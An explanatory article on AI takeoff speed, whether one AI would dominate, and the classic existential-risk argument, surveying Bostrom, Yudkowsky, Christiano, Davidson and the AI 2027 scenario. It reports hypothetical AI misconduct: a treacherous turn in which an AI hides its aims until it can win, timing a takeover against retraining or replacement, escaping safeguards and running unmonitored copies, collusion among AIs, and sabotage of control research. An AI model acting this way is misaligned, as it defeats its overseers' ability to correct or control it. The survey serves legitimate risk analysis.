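# Takeoff speed and the assumption of a single dominant AI in existential-risk arguments

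## Three assumptions behind the classic argument for AI catastrophe

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from about human level to far above it. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a comparable permanent loss, such as people losing control over their future. The best-known argument that AI poses such a risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

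The classic argument depends heavily on three assumptions about takeoff: a highly capable AI appears suddenly, carries out its plans almost without error, and meets no other AI strong enough to resist it. Critics dispute all three, and these disputes explain much of the wider disagreement about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compares Yann LeCun, who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too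 quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Definitions vary, so forecasts do too. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other forecasters they cite require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that the two avoid the term because people disagree so much about its meaning.

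Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a more advanced stage, at which AI is smarter than humanity collectively. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

A discontinuity is a jump in ability well above what the earlier trend predicted. Growth can be extremely fast without one. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such growth to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

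A unipolar outcome is a future shaped by one dominant AI system, or by one group that controls such a system. In a multipolar outcome, several systems or groups shape the future and none can overrule the rest. The usual route to a unipolar outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. In the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter about the subject, some readers offered the Spanish conquests in sixteenth-century America as a possible example. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and local allies.

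### The argument, step by step

Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, set out Bostrom's central argument premise by premise. With the points about timing and rivals written in, it runs like this:

1. Developers build an AI of about human level, and people and AI systems then improve it into a superintelligence. Sudden arrival enters here: the change happens too quickly for anyone to study the systems in between.
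2. An AI can have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. Developers who cannot reliably instil the goal they want may therefore end up with a misaligned superintelligence.
3. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats, so the AI is likely to seek both. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. People hold resources, and they can switch an AI off.
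4. While the AI is weak it behaves well, because misbehaviour would lead people to correct it or shut it down. It acts against them only when it can win. Bostrom's name for this change is the treacherous turn. Near-perfect competence enters here, since the AI must hide its aims and judge its moment correctly.
5. The AI has the means to bring all resources on Earth under its control, and its first attempt succeeds. This step needs near-perfect competence again.
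6. No other AI can stop it. This is the assumption of a single dominant system.
7. The AI puts the Earth's resources to its own use, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control.

Steps 2 and 3 are about goals. They have their own critics, but whether they hold depends little on takeoff speed.

Sudden arrival matters because it leaves no time to notice and correct faults. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so a safety method that works in testing may fail on the dangerous AI. Kraus objects that they never make clear why the two cases should be so sharply divided. They may have in mind a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans. If each generation of AI is only somewhat stronger than the last, developers can keep using each one to make the next safer.

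Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar point in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), an interview published by Howie Lempel, Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris. He argued that if advanced AI spreads gradually through the economy, mild versions of any basic safety fault should appear before extreme ones. He did not think foresight would necessarily be enough, and cited climate change as a problem that people see coming and still handle badly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who compared fast and slow takeoffs, also expect a slow one to leave more time for safety work and carry less risk of a treacherous turn.

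The competence assumption gets less attention, perhaps because the word "superintelligence" seems to include it. Betz's premise is that the AI has the means to take over, but an AI with the means could still fail on its first attempt, and that failure would be a strong warning. The central story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book illustrates how much has to go right. As Kraus recounts it, an AI called Sable gets past its safeguards, steals its own trained parameters, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic, all before it becomes a true superintelligence. If each of those five steps had a 90 per cent chance of success and no failure were recoverable, the whole sequence would succeed about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A clever AI could retry some steps unnoticed, so this figure is too low, but the story still requires people to miss or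 misread every sign along the way.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to conceal 95 per cent of what it is doing would wait, and that only one confident of full concealment would strike. If he is right, a lack of failed attempts should not reassure us. But his argument holds only for an AI that is good at estimating its own chances, because one that overrates itself would act too early.

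Kraus points out that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some of them might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those agents either, so they could collude with each other and leave people out. This answer changes step 6, because the danger now comes from many misaligned systems cooperating instead of one system without equals.

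### Three ways to measure takeoff speed

Bostrom classified takeoff speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same series of reading notes, lists his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). This time is hard to measure because its start and end points are both vague.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that uses world economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. According to AI Impacts, a research group, whenever output has doubled since 3000 BC, it appears to have first doubled over a period four times as long, so a fast takeoff in this sense would break with economic history since then. The label "slow"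 is misleading, because a takeoff that counts as slow on Christiano's test could still be over within a few years. A post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" in place of "slow" and "fast".

The remaining option is to score the AI systems themselves. Sarma and colleagues describe an index that tests AI in ten areas of human cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. Such an index can track progress towards AGI, but it reaches its maximum where takeoff begins. Time horizon, which has no maximum, is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five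 hours for a 50 per cent success rate, which was above the exponential trend. Indices are a natural place to look for discontinuities because they provide a trend to compare new results against. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate occur in a single advance.

The three measures can disagree completely about the same events. Take an invented history in which governments keep AI out of factories, clinics and building sites until 2054:

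| Year | Event | Capability index (first AGI = 100) | Growth in world output that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | A laboratory builds the first AGI | 100 | 3% |
| 2040 | AI outperforms most specialists | 200 | 3% |
| 2052 | AI reaches superintelligence | 320 | 3% |
| 2054 | Governments lift the restrictions | 340 | 110% |

This takeoff is slow by Bostrom's measure because it lasts 22 years. It contains no discontinuity, since the index climbs ten points every year. But it is fast by Christiano's test, because output grows 3 per cent a year, which adds only about 13 per cent over four years, and then more than doubles in a single year. The takeoff would instead be fast by Bostrom's measure and slow by Christiano's if the 2030 system had become superintelligent over a weekend and output had then doubled between 2040 and 2044, before doubling in any single year.

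Such a gap could also arise without restrictions. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an AI-driven part of the economy that starts small and grows much faster than the rest, so its effect on total output is small until AI is close to transforming everything. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth of about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, in which case economic statistics would give no warning.

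### Why the assumptions are separate

A fast takeoff does not imply a single dominant AI, or the reverse, though writers often treat the two together. If five companies reached AGI within two months of one another in 2031, and AI research by AI then made every company's systems ten times as capable each year, growth would be explosive. Yet a two-month lead would make a company's systems only about one and a half times as capable as a rival's, and none of the five could overrule the rest. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model AI risk debates, allows for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement, without any one project pulling ahead. Its table of well-known positions lists both Yudkowsky and Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky expects it to result in one or a few powerful systems, while Christiano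 expects many comparable ones.

Slow growth could also end with a single winner. A government might merge its country's AI companies into one project, with costs so high that nobody else can enter. The AI's ability might then rise steadily for thirty years, until it runs so much of the world's research, industry and defence that no one can overrule whoever controls it. This case is coherent but harder to believe, since rivals would have decades to respond. AI Impacts suggests that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. Christiano, commenting under Grace's notes, agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce such an advantage, especially if it came as a surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Speed therefore makes dominance more likely but does not guarantee it.

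An AI's reliability can vary independently of how fast takeoff is and whether a single AI dominates. An AI could become powerful very quickly, have no rivals, and still expose its plans by making mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

The assumption of sudden arrival contains two claims, which Garfinkel (2020) distinguished in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. One is that AGI will emerge suddenly, and the other is that its abilities will then grow explosively. He thought sudden emergence was the less likely of the two, and complained that people assumed they depend on each other because nobody had kept them apart. We therefore have to identify which assumption a piece of evidence counts against. Smooth progress up to AGI, for example, is little evidence about how many developers will share in it.

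### Ability and its spread through the economy

Growth in what AI can do is also different from growth in what people use it for. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but having many users doesn't mean it has transformed the economy. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that gap comes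 from how the questions were worded.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, suspects that this distinction now explains much of the disagreement about how urgent the danger is. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she observes that many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. She measures the speed of change by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics make in one calendar year. On the classic fast view, that rate barely changes for some months while software improves itself, and then centuries of invention arrive within months or even days. On the slower view, AI needs automated factories before the feedback takes hold, so people outside the laboratories see physical signs first.

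Ability matters most to the takeover argument, because a misaligned AI could become dangerous in the data centre where its developers trained it, before it had any customers. The spread of AI matters more for defence, because wide use exposes small failures and gives capable AI to people who might resist a takeover. There would be the least warning if ability rose fast and AI then spread slowly, and ordinary economic figures would look normal in that case.

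## The case for one AI that arrives suddenly and dominates

### Good's argument

The argument for a sudden takeoff goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

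An intelligence explosion requires many rounds of redesign, though Good left this implicit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third, each better at AI research than the last. But Good's argument does not rule out the possibility that the gains shrink each round until progress stops.

Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He argued that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who quoted this passage in *Technological Singularity*, objected that such a machine would not be humanity's tool. Good's date was wrong, but his argument is about what happens after the first such machine is built, whenever that is.

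### Yudkowsky on self-improvement

Yudkowsky tried to show why the gains would not shrink, first in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson and then at greater length in a 2013 report. Hanson expected many systems to improve together over a longer period.

Yudkowsky's central idea is reinvestment. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of the 2008 posts, he imagined a man who buys a $10,000 bond, receives $500 a year and spends it, so his income never grows. If he reinvested every payment at the same rate, his income would reach about $814 a year after a decade. People reinvest knowledge in better tools, but they have never been able to reinvest it in faster or better-designed brains. An AI is software running on computers, so it could use what it learns to improve itself.

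Most tools give little of this kind of return. The discussion under *Recursion, Magic*, another of the posts, uses the computer mouse as an example. A mouse makes office work easier, but only the benefit that goes into making better tools counts as reinvestment, and computer science might be about as advanced without the mouse.

Full reinvestment could make each improvement arrive faster than the last. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months. If the researchers were themselves programs running on those chips, the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half, so the whole series of doublings would finish within 36 months. Yudkowsky called this the naive version of his argument, because he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

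In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons that eventually result from each neutron in a reactor. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a reaction therefore depends on how soon each neutron produces more neutrons, as well as on how many it produces.

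For AI, *k* is the return on reinvested intelligence. If *k* is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy smoothly, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. Yudkowsky expected *k* to be far above 1, with returns that arrive quickly because an AI can rewrite its code or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories. He pointed out that a gain of 0.1 per cent an hour is far better than a hundredfold gain once a year. Over a year, the hourly gain compounds to more than six-thousandfold.

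Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that each improvement in intelligence was not much harder than the last. Evolution also worked blindly, through mutation and selection, and never used the intelligence it had produced to plan the next change, whereas an AI could. Yudkowsky added that the human brain is probably far from the best possible design, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

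This evidence counts against the claim that intelligence always becomes exponentially harder to improve, but it is a weak guide to how fast an AI would improve. It comes from a single lineage, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and selection for intelligence may have grown stronger over time, which would hide rising difficulty. Improving software by research may also differ in difficulty from improving brains by selection.

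Sudden arrival follows from what Yudkowsky called "bottleneck or breakthrough". An AI too weak to improve itself significantly stalls without human help, while a slightly stronger one keeps improving at an accelerating rate. He thought the range of ability between the two might be narrow. In *Hard Takeoff* he placed the jump at the point where an AI understands how to do AI theory. But this reasoning applies to an AI working alone. An AI that works alongside thousands of human researchers could contribute more each year without stalling or causing an intelligence explosion.

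In 2013 Yudkowsky left open whether sustained self-improvement would take years, months, days or even seconds to produce superintelligence. He did not think one slow AI would change the outcome, because a project that started later and improved faster would overtake it.

### Bostrom's equation for takeoff speed

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, separated the effort that goes into improving an AI from the difficulty of improving it:

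Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. When it is low, a little effort produces a large gain. The equation can't be used to calculate numbers until someone decides how to measure intelligence, effort and resistance, but it shows that growth can speed up because effort rises, resistance falls, or both.

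Bostrom expected the effort that goes into improving an AI to rise in two stages. First, as the AI nears human level, its success attracts money and researchers. Later it reaches what he called the crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. Each gain in intelligence then adds to the effort behind the next.

Even a useful system may be far from the crossover. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace imagines that Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. If its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05 per cent of that time, which barely helps it make the next improvement. To approach the crossover, Google would have to speed up nearly everything its staff do. Grace also used renewable energy to test whether money speeds up research. Public funding rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly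 little relationship between funding and the technical measures of progress. This is evidence from only one field, but it gives some reason to doubt that a surge of investment alone would start an explosion.

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low near human level. Researchers might have every part of a human-level AI except one key insight, and finding it could take the system from below human level to far above it. An AI might also rely on specialised methods while its general reasoner improves steadily without yet affecting the results. Once the reasoner overtakes those methods, the whole system starts improving at the reasoner's pace. People could also misjudge the remaining distance. Yudkowsky had observed that we treat the least intelligent person and Einstein as opposite ends of a scale, although they may be close together on the full range of possible minds. An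 AI could therefore seem stupid for years and then pass quickly through the human range.

A reader commenting under Grace's notes objected that only the missing insight would make improvement easier, and that in the other two cases people failed to notice progress already under way. This is a fair criticism of the claim about recalcitrance, but it weakens the claim about surprise less, because unnoticed progress also leaves people little time to prepare.

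An AI could also advance quickly by drawing on resources that already exist but are unused. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, describes a hardware overhang, in which enough computers exist to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software for them. The first successful program could then spread across those machines at once. Human knowledge could be a similar resource, since an AI that learned to read well might absorb the world's books and websites within days.

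The obvious objection is that developers will have used up these stocks before AI reaches human level. Another of Grace's readers asked why an AI that reads so fast would not already have read most of the internet by then. The history of language models supports this objection, since developers trained them on huge amounts of online text long before the models approached human level at most work. The hardware argument still holds in a weaker form. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the machines that trained the first human-level AI could immediately run a great many copies.

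### How the result depends on recalcitrance

The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that in one of Bostrom's growth models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

A few assumptions produce these numbers. Intelligence, *I*, starts at 1. People supply constant effort, which on its own would double *I* every 18 months. The AI adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, starting at the same level as the human effort. Recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. *I* then grows at a rate of *I* × (1 + *I*) ÷ 26 per month.

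Changing only the assumption about recalcitrance gives very different results:

| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Time until intelligence doubles | Time until it is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| halves | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| doubles | 15 months | about 2,100 years |

The first doubling takes roughly a year in all three cases, so observers could learn little from early progress about which case they were in. The AI also contributes to its own improvement in every row, so self-improvement alone is not enough for a sudden takeoff. Further progress must also stay easy as the easiest improvements run out. Economists have since expressed this requirement as a growth condition that they can try to measure.

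Infinite intelligence is impossible, so the first case must break down at some point. Thorstad notes that a 1960 model of the same general kind predicted an infinite human population by 2026, but growth slowed. The first case could fail in the same way and still matter if fast growth lasted long enough to produce an AI that people could not control.

Bostrom concluded that a takeoff of minutes to years was likely, but he did not rule out a slower one. Grace found the argument unconvincing. In her view, its most disputed step is the claim that growth is already explosive before the crossover or that the crossover comes soon after human level.

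### From a short lead to dominance

Bostrom connected speed to dominance through timing. Suppose the second-placed developer is six months behind the first, and takeoff makes an AI 1,000 times as capable at a steady exponential rate:

| Length of takeoff | Where the follower is when the leader finishes | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Still almost six months from starting | At least 1,000 times |
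| One year | Halfway through | About 32 times |
| Ten years | 95 per cent of the way through | About 1.4 times |

In the one-week case, the leader has nearly six months before any rival begins. The one-year case is less certain, because the follower is already well above human level and might be able to defend itself. After ten years, the two are close, and many more developers have had time to join them.

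The table understates the leader's advantage if growth keeps accelerating. In the fastest of Bostrom's cases above, a developer with a six-month lead is 1.7 times as capable as its rival when the rival starts. The ratio rises to about 8 by the leader's month 17 and nearly 70 by month 17.9. Yudkowsky had this effect in mind when he wrote that a lead of seven days could grow large enough for an AI to shut down or restrict its competitors.

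A lead also lasts longer if rivals cannot copy the leader. Yudkowsky noted that China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year while Australia's grew at 3 per cent, partly because China could import knowledge from elsewhere. Human ancestors, by contrast, moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not pass to the other species. He expected AI projects to resemble the second example because their research would be secret and their designs would be too different for one project to use another's improvements.

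Yudkowsky acknowledged that this might change, and said that Hanson's arguments and the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had moved him somewhat towards expecting many AIs. Later developments have pointed further that way. CeSIA notes that many current language models use the same basic architecture and that laboratories often adopt each other's techniques quickly. But Yudkowsky's expectation depended mainly on the size of the returns. If a discovery brought superintelligence within five seconds, a rival would be unlikely to make the same discovery in those five seconds, and its owner would have no reason to sell it.

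A leader that starts small would need an enormous advantage to dominate. Grace estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader thought this requirement was too strong, because a project might only need to overpower the armed forces, or could steal what it did not produce. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that after a thousandfold increase the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A theory of takeoff speed cannot establish how much superiority an attacker needs, because that is a separate question about attack and defence.

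The reasoning has also spread beyond people who expect AI to escape control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research, after which any gap between the leader and its rivals keeps widening. They believe the winner could then develop weapons that defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent. They also assume that developers can control their AI, so the dominant power would be a company or a state. If that assumption is wrong, the AI itself would have the same advantage.

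### Why a leader would form a singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A decisive strategic advantage lets its holder create a singleton, though the holder might not choose to.

The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is the usual test case. One of Grace's readers suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. The United States did not try, so it is unclear whether it would have succeeded.

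Bostrom argued that an AI might lack the reasons that keep governments from trying to rule the world. A government offered an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably refuse. An AI that cared only about the total resources it could eventually use might accept, since winning could give it access to resources far beyond Earth's. Governments also face moral objections and internal opposition, which a single system with one goal might not.

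Even a cautious AI could want a singleton, because a rival superintelligence is a threat to almost any goal and is easiest to stop before it exists. A benevolent AI might reason the same way. One contributor to Grace's discussion described a singleton that prevents murder, torture and the destruction of society but otherwise leaves people alone.

It is more plausible that an AI would want to take over than that it would gamble on trying. Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis implies that an AI could have almost any attitude to risk, including extreme caution, and a cautious AI might prefer a secure agreement with its rivals to a fight. But if its advantage were so large that a takeover carried almost no risk, caution would no longer be a reason to hold back.

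### Why its holders expect almost no mistakes

An AI that makes mistakes can still carry out a treacherous turn if it acts when its mistakes will not matter. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, its best plan is to behave well for a year.

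The reasoning is strongest when failure is final and the AI expects its chances to improve soon. Suppose it puts its chance of a successful takeover at 40 per cent today and 95 per cent in a year. Waiting is better unless the risk of losing its opportunity during that year exceeds about 58 per cent. It might lose the opportunity if developers discovered its aims, retrained it or replaced it with a newer model. That risk would be small if takeoff lasted only a week, but could be very large if it lasted ten years. An AI that expected its developers to replace it might then act early at poor odds, or never act. The claim that an AI would time its first attempt well therefore depends partly on its arriving suddenly.

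Yudkowsky also had a more direct reason to expect competence. A computer can carry out billions of steps in sequence without error, while a human neuron needs at least a thousandth of a second to recover after firing. An AI could use this speed to think through a plan in far greater depth than its opponents could. But an AI can calculate without error and still be wrong about the world. A plan to deceive people depends on how those particular people will react, and an AI that has never attempted a takeover has little experience to help it judge its chances. Critics expect early systems to overestimate themselves and reveal their aims.

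Yudkowsky's 2013 example shows how hard it is to predict the route in detail. He imagined an AI that solved protein structure prediction, ordered custom molecules from commercial laboratories and used them to build microscopic factories. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem for single proteins, but it was a specialised program, its developers later shared it with scientists worldwide, and no such factories followed. His argument does not depend on this route, since he also allowed that an AI might find a cleverer one.

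### The 2025 restatement

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives much less weight to the speed of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sufficiently intelligent AIs will develop goals that bring them into conflict with people, and that a superintelligence would win. According to the book's publicity text, reprinted in *San Diego book club for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "The contest wouldn't even be close."

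The argument does not need an intelligence explosion before the takeover, since Sable, the AI in the book's story, attacks before it becomes superintelligent. Several misaligned AIs could also take the place of a single one if they colluded. It is harder to drop the assumption that the AIs act almost flawlessly, because a group of AIs that made frequent, visible mistakes would give people warning and time to respond, whether or not the AIs were cooperating.

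A weaker form of the suddenness assumption also remains in the claim that safety methods tested on weaker AIs may fail on the first one able to kill everyone. This claim could be true even if capability rose gradually for years.

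## The case for fast but continuous progress among several developers

### Christiano's argument from slightly worse versions

For one AI to appear suddenly and dominate, it would have to be far more useful than any AI that came shortly before it. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that this is unlikely. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to work out than the technology itself. Somebody will therefore probably build a slightly worse version of world-changing AI first.
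2. That version will still transform the world. Economic growth will be almost as fast as with the better AI, and military capabilities almost as great.
3. Companies and governments compete with one another, so they will use it as soon as it exists. Anyone who waits for the better version will lose ground to those who don't.
4. The same applies to the version before that, and to the one before that. Each system therefore arrives in a world that earlier systems have already changed.

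Christiano expects, for example, that AI able to make world output grow by 50 per cent a year will exist some years before AI able to make it double in a year. If he is right, the first AI strong enough to overpower today's world will face governments and companies that already use AI nearly as good.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected a slow takeoff to produce several powerful systems. A commercial developer would probably license copies of its AI for many uses, and competitors would have time to catch up. They were unsure whether having several systems would be better overall, but thought it would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one and make a failure in any one system less dangerous.

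The second step is probably the weakest. A bridge that stops ten metres short of the far bank is almost finished but carries no traffic. If AI research is like this, an almost complete AI might be of little use, and step 3 would never begin. Christiano noted in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is mostly about whether weaker systems will already have transformed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI.

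Christiano argued that the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which looks like evidence for a threshold of this kind, arose because evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. A small change in the brain could therefore bring a large gain in both. AI developers, he argued, aim at usefulness directly and will have taken most of the easy gains along the way. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

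### How fast a "slow" takeoff would be

Even a slow takeoff, by Christiano's test, includes a four-year doubling of world output, which means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against about 3 per cent now. The world economy has never grown at close to that rate. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, put numbers on the process in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His answer depends on effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms. Dividing the extra effective compute that developers need by the speed at which it grows gives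 the length of takeoff:

| Estimate | Extra effective compute needed | Growth per year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100-fold | 6 months |
| Median | about 3,000 times | about 20-fold | 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million times | about threefold | 16 years |

None of these estimates includes a discontinuity. The starting point of 20 per cent is arbitrary, and the range is wide enough to cover almost all views. But at the median, steady progress would still produce a takeoff shorter than one term of most governments. Much of the change would also come late in the takeoff because, as *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains, early AI systems speed up AI research only a little, while systems near human level could do the vast majority of it.

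### Three feedback loops and whom they favour

AI can speed up its own development by several routes, and they differ in who gains. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguished three feedback loops:

- **Software.** AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI on the same chips.
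- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the power stations, mines and machinery that supply them.

The software loop could run fastest, because a developer can test a new algorithm in days or weeks, whereas a new factory currently takes years to build. A company that already has the chips, the code and the best AI could also run the whole loop inside its own data centres with very little outside input, keep its discoveries secret, and turn a small lead into a large one before anyone else noticed.

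Better chips help a developer only after someone manufactures them. A handful of specialised firms in several countries design the chips, make them and build the machines that make them, so an AI company would have to share its gains with these firms or pay for their cooperation. Full production involves many more people and requires land, energy, raw materials, a large manufacturing base and permission to build. An AI company has almost none of these, but countries with industry and territory do, so a country with slightly worse AI could overtake one with better AI if it built faster.

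Economists and forecasters disagree about whether the software loop can keep going on its own. If it can, one company might dominate before the wider loops have properly started. If it stalls, takeoff could still happen, but over a longer period, across many firms and states, and in plain view.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the world could be in serious trouble in either case. They expect that AI capable of doing research will bring about a century's worth of technological progress within a few years, and they think existing trends in computing power and algorithms could be enough for this without a runaway software loop. Governments would then have little time to make decisions about new weapons, the concentration of power and the treatment of digital minds. These problems could arise without a single dominant AI, though one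 could make them worse.

### AI 2027

The most detailed account of a fast and continuous takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. His co-author Eli Lifland retold the story and explained many of the choices behind it in an interview with Filan (2026) on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP.

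The leader is an invented American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, its AI systems help it make progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as people alone could. In the middle of that year, the Chinese government merges its country's AI projects, whose models are about six months behind. As OpenBrain comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027, China steals the trained parameters of OpenBrain's best model, which reduces the lag to a few months. OpenBrain soon runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding system, and by September it runs 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, at about 50 times human speed. The company reaches superintelligence in December 2027.

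By then there have been warnings. Staff have caught the AI apparently sabotaging research into how to control it, and someone has leaked the evidence to the press. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down, and the story then splits into two endings.

If the committee races on, Agent-4 trains its successor to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. Government and business hand over more and more decisions because the AI makes them better than people do. Robots build factories that build more robots through 2028 and 2029. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, negotiate a sham peace, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee instead slows down for a few months, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and its systems turn out aligned. The authors thought the first ending more likely. They also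 tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within a few months, but couldn't make the politics realistic.

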